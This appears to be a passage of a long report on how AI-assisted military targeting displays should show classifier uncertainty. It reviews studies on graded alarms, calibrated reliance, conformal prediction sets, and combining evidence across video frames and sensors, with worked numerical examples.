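A graded alarm shows one of a few fixed messages instead of a confidence score. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared a plain alarm, which showed "Danger" or "Safe", with a graded one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which were in 30 percent of the bags. The alarms were right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, with six students at each accuracy level.

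Zhou gives the number of bags expected to receive each message, so we can calculate what percentage of the bags with each message held a forbidden item. The table shows these percentages.

| Aid's reliability | Plain "Danger" | Graded "Danger" | "Warning" | "Possible safe" | Graded "Safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 69% | 41% | 20% | 9% |
| 80% | 63% | 77% | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 79% | 89% | 43% | 22% | 2% |

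"Danger" was more trustworthy in the graded version than in the plain one because the graded version labeled doubtful bags "Warning" instead. But most bags labeled "Warning" were harmless, and the word doesn't suggest that. Zhou's instructions explained that the aid was less confident about these bags, but the listed meanings of the labels gave no percentages.

At 70 and 80 percent reliability, students' sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two alarms. At 90 percent, they did clearly worse with the graded alarm. Their sensitivity was 1.87, below the 2.56 the aid would have achieved alone, whereas with the plain alarm they were about 11 percent above the aid. This is odd, because the graded alarm contained all the information in the plain one, and students could have treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". Perhaps the less certain messages led students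 to overrule an aid that was usually right.

The result may also be partly due to chance. Each group had six people, and each person saw only about 30 forbidden items with each alarm, so a few mistakes could change the average a lot. The result is a reason to test a graded alarm at the reliability it will have in use, but it isn't strong evidence that good aids should leave out their uncertainty.

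### Words from a language model

A language model can generate a sentence that expresses doubt, such as "this is probably a launcher". Unlike Zhou's "Warning", which covered a fixed range of the aid's internal evidence, "probably" has no fixed range unless designers give it one. A model that summarizes detections might write "probably" about a box scored 0.95 and another scored 0.55, just because the word is common in similar reports. One operator may also take the word to mean 60 percent and another 90 percent.

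Confidence is even harder to convey in a summary of several detections. Suppose a vision model reports three launchers near a river, each with a well-calibrated score of 0.8, and its errors are independent. The chance that all three are real is only 51 percent (0.8³), while the chance that at least one is real is over 99 percent. "There are probably three launchers near the river" is then barely true, although "probably" fairly describes each detection on its own. An operator who reads only that sentence can't tell which calculation, if any, it is based on.

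Designers could allow the model only a short list of phrases, tie each to a range of tested scores, and print the range beside the phrase. They would have to check the phrases as they would scores, by counting how many statements containing "probably" turned out to be right. None of the military experiments above tested such sentences, and their results for numbers and bars may not apply to them.

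### Why better reliance may not improve decisions

Machine-learning researchers have studied the difference between relying on an aid at the right times and making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers answered each case themselves, then chose whether to keep their answer or use the model's. Half saw a score, expressed as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that the scores were well calibrated.

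Workers who saw the model's confidence scores used its answer more often when the score was above 80 percent. Workers who didn't see the scores relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Showing the scores improved trust calibration but did not make the final answers more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that the same cases were difficult for both the workers and the model. Alone, the workers were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent. The model did better at every level of confidence, so workers who kept their own answer when it was unsure gained nothing on average. Some workers knew the person's marital status, which their version of the model lacked, but this made no significant difference. Each combination of conditions had only nine workers, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

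Suppose an operator and an aid each decide whether an object is a launcher, and their mistakes are independent. The aid's confidence score matters only when they disagree, in which case exactly one of them is right. The table gives the calculated results for 100 objects.

| Aid's score (well calibrated) | Operator's accuracy alone | Disagreements | Aid right | Operator right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
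| 0.60 | 55% | 49 | 27 | 22 |
| 0.60 | 75% | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 75% | 28 | 24 | 4 |

An operator who is right 55 percent of the time should follow the aid even at a score of 0.60. Overruling it because the score is low would lead to more mistakes, even though it would look like good judgment. An operator who is right 75 percent of the time, perhaps from knowing that a construction firm parks its cranes nearby, should overrule the aid at 0.60 and follow it at 0.95. The score improves this operator's decisions by showing when to rely on that knowledge. If the same camouflage netting fools both the operator and the aid, they will disagree less often and the score will help less.

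*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) found a similar gap in an undersea threat-detection task. Participants' use of the software's cues was reasonably well calibrated, but when alert they detected and classified targets no better with the cues than without them. The cues may still have helped when participants were tired, since performance with them did not decline with fatigue.

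The best evidence that a changing confidence score can improve decisions comes from a study of pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence score as it changed. The pilots who saw the changing score had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

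This may have worked because the pilots, unlike Zhang and colleagues' workers, could see how the aircraft behaved after they acted and combine that with the aid's rising or falling confidence. An analyst looking at a photograph of a possible launcher usually gets no such feedback before a strike.

Spain and Zhang and colleagues also gave people scores that matched the aid's real accuracy. Scores on a wartime display may not, and the more closely an operator follows miscalibrated scores, the more damage can result. The Air Force missile detector described earlier was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was about 90 percent. If an operator accepted nine in ten of its detections, in line with that confidence, and had no other evidence, about three-quarters of the accepted detections would be wrong.

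### The operator's own confidence

An operator who disagrees with an aid has to weigh its score against their own certainty. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question before seeing an AI's answer, and knew the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy, but only to 49.8 percent, so most would probably have done better by copying the AI. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting one by about 42 percent. Explanations from the AI then made participants more confident without making them more accurate.

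*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found a moderate correlation (0.48) between participants' confidence and their accuracy. In the same experiment, participants who saw an AI's prediction were slightly more confident than those who worked alone.

It would be more worrying if an operator's confidence moved towards the aid's score. Suppose an analyst is 50 percent sure that an object is a launcher, sees a score of 0.9 and becomes 80 percent sure. A commander who then hears that both the software and the analyst are confident may think there are two independent pieces of evidence, when the analyst's added confidence came from the software. The 2020 experiment doesn't establish that this happens, because it compared people with and without advice. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same images with different scores and see whether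 their confidence changed with the score.

Fatigue can also make an operator's confidence less informative. In the undersea experiment, tired participants got worse at judging whether their own answers were right, mainly because they became more confident in their false alarms.

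## Single labels, ranked lists and prediction sets

Suppose a model scores a vehicle at the edge of a wood 0.52 for "tank", 0.27 for "self-propelled gun", 0.16 for "bus" and 0.05 for "tractor". A display that shows only the best label draws a box labeled "tank". Adding the score changes this to "tank 0.52", so the operator can see that the label is uncertain but not what else the vehicle might be. Mistaking a self-propelled gun for a tank may make no difference, but a bus could be carrying passengers.

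### What one label leaves out

The display could easily include the second-ranked class, because the model has already scored every class and the software discards all but the top one. Research on target recognition has mostly focused on the top label. *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, a conference paper on radar images, says the field had generally overlooked the analyst's need for a clear measure of confidence in each identification.

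A single label also hides the possibility that the object belongs to none of the model's classes. The model would still label a combine harvester by the same wood as a tank, a gun, a bus or a tractor. An analyst can say when they don't recognize an object, but the model needs a separate warning for unfamiliar objects. The warnings that Rainey's team tested often flagged images that the networks had labeled correctly.

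Even a correct type label doesn't establish an object's status, meaning whose it is and whether anyone may lawfully attack it. A truck can carry shells or flour, and a tank can belong to the operator's own side. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A photograph may show an object's nature and location, but it rarely shows how the object is being used and can't show what anyone would gain by destroying it.

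A classifier trained on images labeled "hostile truck" and "civilian truck" would produce scores for both. But it would learn whatever clues the labelers had relied on, perhaps paint or distance from the front line, and would keep applying them after the front had moved.

On air-defense consoles, the main symbol gives a status, such as friendly, hostile or unknown, and the type is an added detail. The Vincennes's label "unknown assumed enemy" at least showed that the status was an assumption. The "F-14" tag gave only a type, but for an aircraft leaving an Iranian airfield, it also implied that the aircraft was hostile. Patriot's "anti-radiation missile" label implied the same about its target, because no crew expects a friendly missile to fly at its own radar. On the newer displays, the box gives a type and the operator has to supply the status. That step is easy to skip if nearly every class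 the model can assign is a weapon.

The consoles also showed one category per track. On the Vincennes, no one added the officer's warning of a "possible COMAIR" to the tag on the large screens, although "F-14 / POSS COMAIR" would have fit. A second label might not have saved the airliner, but it would have kept the alternative in view after the officer stopped speaking.

A display could give type and status separate fields and leave the status blank until a person or another source fills it in. Showing several possible types, as the methods below do, does not help determine status.

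### Ranked lists

A ranked list, or top-*k* list, shows the model's *k* highest-scoring classes. With *k* = 3, the vehicle by the wood would appear as "tank, self-propelled gun, bus". Such lists contain the right answer more often than a single label does. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) used a model that sorted photographs of everyday objects into 20 classes. The model ranked the right label first 83 percent of the time and in its top three 95 percent of the time.

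The fixed length is a drawback. A vehicle that scored 0.98 for "tank" would still get three labels, two of them with almost no support. If five classes scored about 0.2 each, the list would leave out two that were about as likely as the others. Designers also can't set the error rate in advance. They choose *k* and then measure how often the list omits the right label.

### How conformal prediction builds a list

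A prediction set is a list whose length varies, usually with more labels when the model is less sure. The best-known way to build one is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). Engineers can add it to almost any trained classifier without changing the model. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

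1. Engineers collect labeled images that the model did not see in training. Suppose they have 499.
2. For each image, they calculate a nonconformity score, which is high when the model did badly. The simplest is 1 minus the model's score for the true class, so a real tank that scored 0.30 for "tank" has a nonconformity score of 0.70.
3. They choose the coverage, which is how often the list should contain the true class, and sort the nonconformity scores from lowest to highest. For *n* images and a coverage of 1 − *α*, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. For 90 percent coverage, that is 500 × 0.9, or the 450th score.
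4. For each new image, the software lists every class whose nonconformity score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 450th score is 0.85, the software lists every class that scores at least 0.15. The vehicle by the wood gets "tank, self-propelled gun, bus", and "tractor" drops out. The method guarantees that

probability that the list contains the true class ≥ 1 − *α*

If the new image comes from the same source as the 499, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 500. The chance that it ranks among the lowest 450 is therefore 450 in 500, and whenever it does, the list includes the true class. Statisticians call the assumption behind this proof exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the 500 images would not change their joint probability. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but a poor model's lists will be long.

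*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* treats the method as a series of tests, which helps in reading a list. The software checks whether each class's score is low enough to rule that class out. In 50 of the 499 calibration images, the correct class scored 0.15 or less, so a score of 0.16 isn't low enough to rule out a bus. "Bus" on the list therefore means "not ruled out", which is a weaker claim than "likely".

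Someone still has to choose the coverage. The table uses invented thresholds for two other levels.

| Coverage | Position of the threshold | Lowest score listed | List for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400th | 0.25 | Tank, self-propelled gun |
| 90% | 450th | 0.15 | Tank, self-propelled gun, bus |
| 95% | 475th | 0.04 | Tank, self-propelled gun, bus, tractor |

At 80 percent coverage, the list would show the operator two armored vehicles but not a bus. At a much lower coverage, the cutoff score might be 0.60 and the list would be empty, which an operator could easily take to mean that the object was unknown.

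The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, so a single display's coverage can differ from its target. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how far. With 499 calibration images and a target of 90 percent, coverage would usually be between about 87 and 93 percent. With 49 images, it could be anywhere from about 80 to 97 percent.

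### Whether people decide better with prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested in a randomized trial whether these lists help people more than lists of fixed length. The 600 paid online participants gave 42,500 responses. In the main part, 450 people each did one of three tasks: naming an everyday object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a conformal list.

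The researchers set the conformal coverage to match that of the top-three lists. They told participants how often the lists contained the correct answer, but hid the scores and the order of the labels. The table shows how the model and its lists performed on the test material.

| Task | Model's first label right | Answer in the top three | Answer on the conformal list | Average length of the conformal list |
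|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (20 classes) | 83% | 95% | 94% | 1.7 |
| Emotions (10 classes) | 67% | 94% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Names (10 classes) | 91% | 98% | 98% | 1.8 |

People were more accurate with conformal lists than with top-three lists on all three tasks, although the top-three lists contained the answer at least as often. On the emotion task, they were right 59 percent of the time with conformal lists and 55 percent with top-three lists. They did best when the list had only one label. The lists had no consistent effect on speed. Conformal lists clearly saved time on the name task, but people without help were fastest on the emotion task.

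The conformal lists may have helped because they were shorter, or because their length showed people when the model was unsure. The main trial can't separate these explanations. In a follow-up on emotions, 50 new participants saw conformal lists with an average of 2.8 labels, and accuracy fell two points to 57 percent. That fits the first explanation, but such a small difference between groups of 50 could easily be chance.

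The lists made people more accurate, but on emotions and names, people with either kind of list were still less accurate than the model's first label alone. On objects, people did better than the model even without help.

That trial offered few choices. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 600 people each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. A quarter of them had no help. The others saw the model's top label with its score, its top ten labels with scores, or a conformal list built for 95 percent coverage and sorted by the model's confidence. The researchers had blurred twelve of each person's photographs or covered them with artificial snow or frost, which put them outside the model's usual conditions.

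Overall, people were right 41 percent of the time without help and 63, 64 and 66 percent with the three displays, so the choice of display hardly mattered on average. It mattered much more for some kinds of picture. On easy distorted pictures, people were right 90 percent of the time with the top label, 86 percent with the top ten and 80 percent with the conformal list, even though all three displays always contained the right answer. The results were different for hard distorted pictures.

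| Display | Answer shown, lists of about 30 | People right | Answer shown, lists of about 91 | People right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | not applicable | 24% | not applicable | 52% |
| Top label | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Conformal list | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

The conformal list nearly doubled unaided accuracy on the pictures where it contained about 30 labels. On those where it contained about 91, it made no difference, while the top label and the top ten made people less accurate than they were with no help. Each half of the table covers only ten pictures, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern suggests that a conformal list is safest when the model is most often wrong and that a single label is better when the model is usually right.

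Participants did not always choose the right label when it was on the list. On hard pictures without distortion, they were right 74 percent of the time when the lists averaged 8 labels and 53 percent when they averaged about 51. In about 60 percent of their wrong answers, the right label was on the list. A military model with 20 vehicle classes couldn't produce lists as long as 51 labels, so this problem should be smaller on a targeting display.

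About 39 percent of participants with a conformal list said they looked at it first and then judged its labels, while about 23 percent said they formed their own idea first and then checked whether the list included it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that someone who checks a list for confirmation relies on a mistaken idea of how the software makes it. The list for a bus might well include "tank", so an analyst who already believes the vehicle is a tank gets only weak support from finding that label there.

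### Restricting people to the list

Straitouri and colleagues proposed a stricter approach in 2022, requiring people to choose from the list so that they no longer had to judge when to trust the model. The researchers tested the idea on simulated experts. When the list excluded a label, the simulation divided that label's probability among the remaining labels in proportion to their own probabilities.

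Suppose an analyst looking at tanks answers "tank" 60 percent of the time, "self-propelled gun" 20 percent, and "bus" and "tractor" 10 percent each. If the analyst must choose from a list containing only "tank" and "self-propelled gun", they will be right 75 percent of the time (60 ÷ 80). If the list omits "tank", they can't be right. With 90 percent coverage, meaning that 90 percent of the lists include "tank", overall accuracy would be 67.5 percent (0.9 × 75), compared with 60 percent without lists. If coverage fell below 80 percent, the analyst would do better without them.

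*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then tested the design on 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about noisy photographs. The 16 classes included "truck", "car" and "airplane". People alone were right 76 percent of the time and the model 85 percent. In the strict version, participants had to choose a label from the list. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and choose from the remaining labels. People were more accurate with the strict version at every level of coverage worth considering.

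The researchers attribute this to people making poor use of the option to answer outside the list. In the lenient version, people gave a right answer that was missing from the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was listed. This is only a partial explanation, because some of those wrong answers would have been other labels on the list, which the strict version also allows.

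A strict list harms people who would have chosen the right label on their own but can't because the list omits it. In the tank example, if the images whose right label is missing are no harder than the rest, about 6 answers in 100 change from right to wrong (10 percent of 60) and 13 or 14 change from wrong to right. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to keep such harm below a chosen rate. The method can reduce accuracy, and it depends on an unverifiable assumption about people's behavior.

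For sorting photographs, losing 6 answers to gain 13 or 14 is a good exchange. On a targeting display, the 6 could include a case where an analyst sees a bus but can choose only "tank" or "self-propelled gun". Straitouri and colleagues note that experts should be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. Although the "Other" option lowered accuracy in the experiment, a display used to nominate targets would need at least a "none of these" button, so that an operator could record a disagreement and stop a mistaken nomination.

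Newer work pairs a model with several experts. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to pass cases among them, and notes that earlier studies had paired a model with only one. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) uses the model's prediction set to choose which experts' answers to combine, and reports that this beats simpler ways of choosing. It assumes that the experts answer independently, but two analysts looking at the same blurred photograph probably won't.

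*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) notes that studies usually give a person one list before they decide. It also cites a method that builds lists step by step, and people answered more accurately with these lists than with standard conformal lists. The standard method is therefore probably not the best one for people, whom its guarantee does not take into account.

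### Radar and aerial images

Researchers have started to apply the method to the kinds of images shown on targeting displays. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) builds prediction sets for recognizing targets in radar images, including when some objects belong to no known class, and uses only a small amount of real radar data for training and calibration. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) applies the method to aerial pictures of varied events, using networks that were already trained on other images and needed few new labels.

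*The Uncertain Object* deals directly with surveillance and reconnaissance, applying conformal methods to a detector that searches aerial and satellite images. It measured uncertainty about both the detection and the object's location. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied conformal methods to aircraft landing systems, aiming for a chosen level of risk that the bounding box fails to locate the runway properly. Such a guarantee doesn't establish that the object in the box is a runway.

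Detectors complicate the coverage guarantee. Like score calibration, coverage calculated from detections ignores every launcher that the model missed. When a box contains no vehicle, the list can be right only if "nothing" is one of its possible entries. At the low threshold in the earlier launcher example, 92 percent of the boxes were false, and a list that offered only vehicle types would be wrong for any of them that surrounded a shed or a rock.

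All four works tested models. The experiments with people used online participants and everyday pictures or text, so they are weak evidence about how imagery analysts would use a list of vehicles.

### What the coverage figure does not promise

The lists can reach 90 percent coverage overall even if they never include one of the classes. If 4 percent of the vehicles are buses and "bus" never appears on the list for a real bus, 94 percent coverage of the other vehicles is enough to reach 90 percent overall. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, raised this problem at the Army workshop that the National Academies summarized. He pointed out that with a 95 percent guarantee, a group that makes up less than 5 percent of cases might have no coverage at all.

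One remedy is to calibrate each class separately, using only the bus images to set the threshold for "bus". This gives each class its own guarantee but needs enough images of each. With fewer than nine calibration images of buses, the only way to meet a 90 percent guarantee for buses is to put "bus" on every list. Roth suggested a more elaborate method for overlapping groups, such as trucks, snow scenes and images from one sensor.

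Calibrating each class separately usually makes the lists longer. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) looked for a compromise on large collections of plant and wildlife images, where many species are rare. It adjusted the model's scores for how common each class was, and simulated the people who would read the lists. The adjustment raised accuracy on the worst-served classes and lowered it only slightly on the best-served ones. For a targeting display, calibrating the civilian classes separately seems worth a few extra labels.

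Operators may also read the percentage as the chance that the list in front of them contains the right label. Hullman and colleagues found the same mistake in some applied research papers, which describe the lists as measures of uncertainty for individual cases. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual image without further assumptions about the data. A more accurate caption would be "on test images like this one, 9 lists in 10 contained the right label".

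Even that caption misleads if operators open only the lists that interest them. Suppose the software makes 10,000 lists with 90 percent coverage, so 1,000 of them can omit the true class. If 180 lists contain only "launcher" and 80 of those objects are launchers, the other 100 lists are wrong but fall within the 1,000 permitted misses. An operator who opened only the 180 launcher lists would find 44 percent of them right. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) describes this problem and develops ways to limit the error rate among the lists that people select. For a targeting display, that rate is more useful than the average over all detections in the region.

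The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution shift, because the new images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. If snow pushed the true class below 0.15 in 30 percent of images instead of 10, coverage would fall to 70 percent. Longer lists can limit the drop. In the experiment with blurred and snowy pictures, Zhang and colleagues found that coverage tended to stay around 80 percent, against a target of 95, because the lists grew as the model's confidence fell. But this protection fails if the model's confidence stays high when its answers are wrong. That happened with the Air Force missile detector, so its lists would probably have been short and mostly wrong.

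Hullman and colleagues describe two repairs. If engineers know how the new images differ from the calibration images, they can give more weight to the calibration images that most resemble the new ones. Otherwise, the software can adjust its threshold after each miss, but someone has to report promptly what the object really was, which is often impossible in a war.

An enemy can also cause the shift on purpose. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes disturbing the calibration images as an attacker might. If the disturbance is chosen well, coverage stays within a chosen margin over a continuous range of attack strengths. This is useful against known forms of tampering, but an enemy using paint and netting may not stay within that range.

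### Longer lists and wrong labels

Calibrating the lists separately for each group can make the people who read them less accurate for some groups. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had another 600 people judge occupations from photographs, occupations from biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. With ordinary conformal lists, the odds of a right answer rose 34 percent for photographs of younger people and 8 percent for photographs of older people. When the researchers calibrated each age group separately, the odds rose 37 percent for the younger group and fell 9 percent for the older one.

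Equal coverage widened the gap between groups in all three tasks, though few of the figures for individual age groups were statistically significant. The likely reason is that equal coverage required longer lists for the groups that were harder for the model, and people do better with short lists. The researchers recommend making the lists equally long for each group instead.

That advice suits a system that should benefit everyone equally, but it may not suit a targeting display, where the "groups" might be snow scenes and summer scenes. Equal list lengths would mean lower coverage in snow, so more of the lists for real buses would leave out "bus". A longer list would probably help an analyst less, but it would at least show which labels the model hadn't ruled out.

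Longer lists also take time to read. In the 1,000-category experiment, people with ten labels or a conformal list took slightly longer than those with one label or none. An analyst can spend a few seconds on each image, but a gunner may not have that time. Designers can shorten the lists by lowering the coverage, at the risk of omitting the correct label, or by using a better model. In their first trial, Cresswell and colleagues compared two models on the everyday objects. The model whose first label was right 83 percent of the time produced more single-label lists than the one whose first label was right 61 percent of the time.

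A wrong label on the list can also mislead people. In the same trial, people with lists tended to do worse than unaided people on classes that the model recognized badly, such as bandages, batteries and buckets. An operator who already expects a tank can pick "tank" from the list and feel that the list supports the choice, much as the coordinator on the Vincennes fitted the readings to an expected F-14. A single wrong label can have the same effect and may do more damage. On the hard distorted pictures, people who saw only the model's top label did worse than those who had the conformal list.

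How much a list misleads may depend on how the operator uses it. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that prediction sets are the best form of advice for someone who plans for the worst case. A commander who followed that rule would treat the vehicle by the wood as a bus until other evidence ruled that out. But a list with no civilian object on it would not be enough to justify firing, because at 90 percent coverage one list in ten lacks the true class.

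Someone less cautious might treat the three entries as equally likely and give "bus" one chance in three, though its score was only 0.16. The number of entries also depends on how finely the engineers divided the classes. If the model had distinguished three kinds of tank, the list might have contained four armored vehicles and one bus, and the bus would have looked less likely without any change in the image. Showing the scores would help if they were well calibrated. Grouping the entries by what matters to the decision would also help, such as "armored vehicle 0.79, bus 0.16".

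## Showing how a classification changed over time and across sensors

A drone's camera can record the same vehicle more than a thousand times in a minute, and a classifier may not give it the same label each time. Software can combine these results into one label for the vehicle's track, and a display may show only that label. Combining results usually makes the label more accurate, but it can also turn weak evidence into near certainty. An operator who sees only the label can't tell which has happened.

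### From frames to a track

Before combining labels, the software has to determine which detections show the same object, a step called data association. A simple tracker matches each box in a new frame with the earlier box that overlaps it most or has the nearest center. Other trackers predict where each object will be, often by assuming a constant speed and direction, and look for a box there. Some also compare what the objects look like. When one truck drives behind a building and another comes out, any of these trackers can give the second truck the first one's track number and label.

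Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference*, tested seven trackers on wildlife videos as a way to stop "label flickering", in which an animal's predicted species changes from frame to frame. With the nearest-center tracker, a majority vote over bursts of four frames raised accuracy from 45 to 49 percent on one set of videos, and combining the classifier's scores raised it to 51 percent. On the other two sets, combining scores raised accuracy from 77 to 82 percent and from 22 to 23 percent. The smallest gain came on the set where the classifier was usually wrong, possibly because it made the same mistake in every frame.

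The standard way to combine scores is Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each class after every frame. With *c* for a class and *z*ₜ for the evidence in frame *t*:

new probability of *c* = old probability of *c* × P(*z*ₜ | *c*) ÷ sum of the same product over all classes

P(*z*ₜ | *c*) is how likely the evidence in the frame would be if the object really belonged to class *c*. With only two classes, odds are easier to use:

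new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If a launcher is three times as likely as a crane to produce a given frame, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the frame triples the odds of "launcher" over "crane".

Even a well-calibrated classifier score reflects how common each class was in the training data, so it isn't quite the number that this formula needs. Muthivhi and colleagues multiply the scores directly, which works if the classes were equally common in training. Suppose instead that cranes outnumber launchers nine to one, both in the training data and where the drone is flying. The classifier gives each of five independent frames a score of 0.25 for "launcher" and 0.75 for "crane". Multiplying the scores gives "launcher" a probability of 0.4 percent. But each frame on its own triples the odds of "launcher", from 1:9 to 1:3, so the correct probability after all five is 96 percent.

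### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula also assumes that the frames are independent given the true class, meaning that one misleading frame doesn't make the next more likely to mislead. Suppose the odds between "launcher" and "crane" start even, and five frames each favor "launcher" 3 to 1. If the frames are independent, the odds become 3⁵, or 243 to 1, which is a 99.6 percent probability of "launcher". If all five repeat the same evidence, only one counts, so the odds are 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

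Consecutive video frames are usually closer to the second case. At 30 frames a second, five frames cover a sixth of a second. The drone hardly moves in that time, so a crane's arm that looks like a missile tube in one frame will look like one in the next. If the five frames amount to two independent views, the right figure is 90 percent.

Calibrating the classifier on single images doesn't solve this. Each frame's 75 percent could match the test results while the combined 99.6 percent was still far too high. Engineers would have to check each track's combined score against what the object turned out to be.

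Trackers can avoid some of the double counting. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) describes a tracker for cars, pedestrians and cyclists that reclassifies an object only when it has a new, independent observation. Once the score is high enough, the software locks the class and stops classifying. This saves computing time, but the label will stay the same even if the tracker jumps to another vehicle.

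*Fusion framework and multimodality for the Laplacian approximation of Bayesian neural networks* (2023) treats one network's predictions over a sequence of images as correlated. In one example, a lynx walks past a camera and the network labels the last picture "wolf", but the combined label correctly remains "lynx". If a wolf had followed the lynx and the tracker had treated them as the same animal, the combined label would have wrongly remained "lynx".

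Labels can also become harder to change as a track gets longer. *Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software* (2023) deliberately reduces the weight of new frames over time, because an object seen for a long time is unlikely to change class. The ordinary formula has a similar problem. Suppose a tracker follows a launcher for ten minutes, with every frame favoring "launcher" over "truck" 4 to 1, and then jumps to a truck whose frames favor "truck" 4 to 1. The display would label the truck "launcher" for another ten minutes, until the odds returned to even.

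### Combining sensors

The same arithmetic works across sensors. A camera shows an object's shape, a radar measures its position and speed, and a receiver that picks up radio or radar transmissions can sometimes identify the equipment that sent them. Suppose the odds that an object is a launcher start even, and the camera evidence multiplies them by 3, the radar evidence by 2 and an intercepted signal by 5. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 30 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent.

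Signals can be hard to match to a particular box because a receiver may give only a direction or a rough area. If the signal in this example came from a different vehicle 500 meters away, the odds for the vehicle in the box should be 6 to 1, a probability of 86 percent.

Different sensors probably share fewer mistakes than consecutive frames do, so fusion can add real information. But it can also count the same observation twice. For example, an analyst looks at the drone's picture and writes "launcher", and a clerk enters the report in a database. The fusion software later treats the entry as a second source and raises the odds that the vehicle is a launcher, although nobody has looked at it again.

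Some systems feed all the data into a single network, which makes it even harder to see which data a label is based on. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that such networks often rely on whichever input is easiest to learn from. A network's overall accuracy doesn't show which input it relied on.

A fused label can also rest on only one sensor because the other detected nothing. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) tested a drone detector that combines an ordinary camera with an infrared one. Both cameras detected something in 72 to 79 percent of test frames, and only one did in 16 to 22 percent. The paper's measure of conflict between the cameras was zero in every frame where only one camera detected something, because it counts only support for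 rival labels and a camera with no detection supports no label. A warning based on that measure would therefore never alert an operator to these frames.

### What the current label leaves out

The following invented history belongs to one track, which the map shows as "launcher".

| Time | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | Database | "Launcher", from an old survey |
| 09:00 | Satellite photograph | Crane 0.55, launcher 0.40 |
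| 09:05 | Analyst | Changes the label to "crane" |
| 09:40 | Drone camera | Launcher 0.60, crane 0.35 |
| 09:41 | Drone camera | Crane 0.50, launcher 0.45 |
| 09:42–10:25 | None | Cloud blocks the view |
| 10:26 | Drone camera | Launcher 0.75, crane 0.20 |
| 10:26 | Radar | Vehicle-sized object, type unknown |

The leading class has changed three times since 09:00, which suggests the model can't reliably tell this object from a crane. The satellite photograph and the latest drone picture suggest different classes. Nobody was watching for about 43 minutes, so the vehicle seen at 10:26 may not be the one seen at 09:41. An analyst had corrected the label, but the software overwrote the correction when newer frames arrived.

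The database entry may be the most important item the display leaves out. If the software starts with odds of 9 to 1 for "launcher" because of an old record, a new picture that favors "crane" 3 to 1 still leaves "launcher" ahead by 3 to 1. The operator sees a current label of "launcher" at 75 percent and cannot tell that the only current evidence favors "crane." An outdated record also played a part in the 2026 strike at Minab, in Iran.

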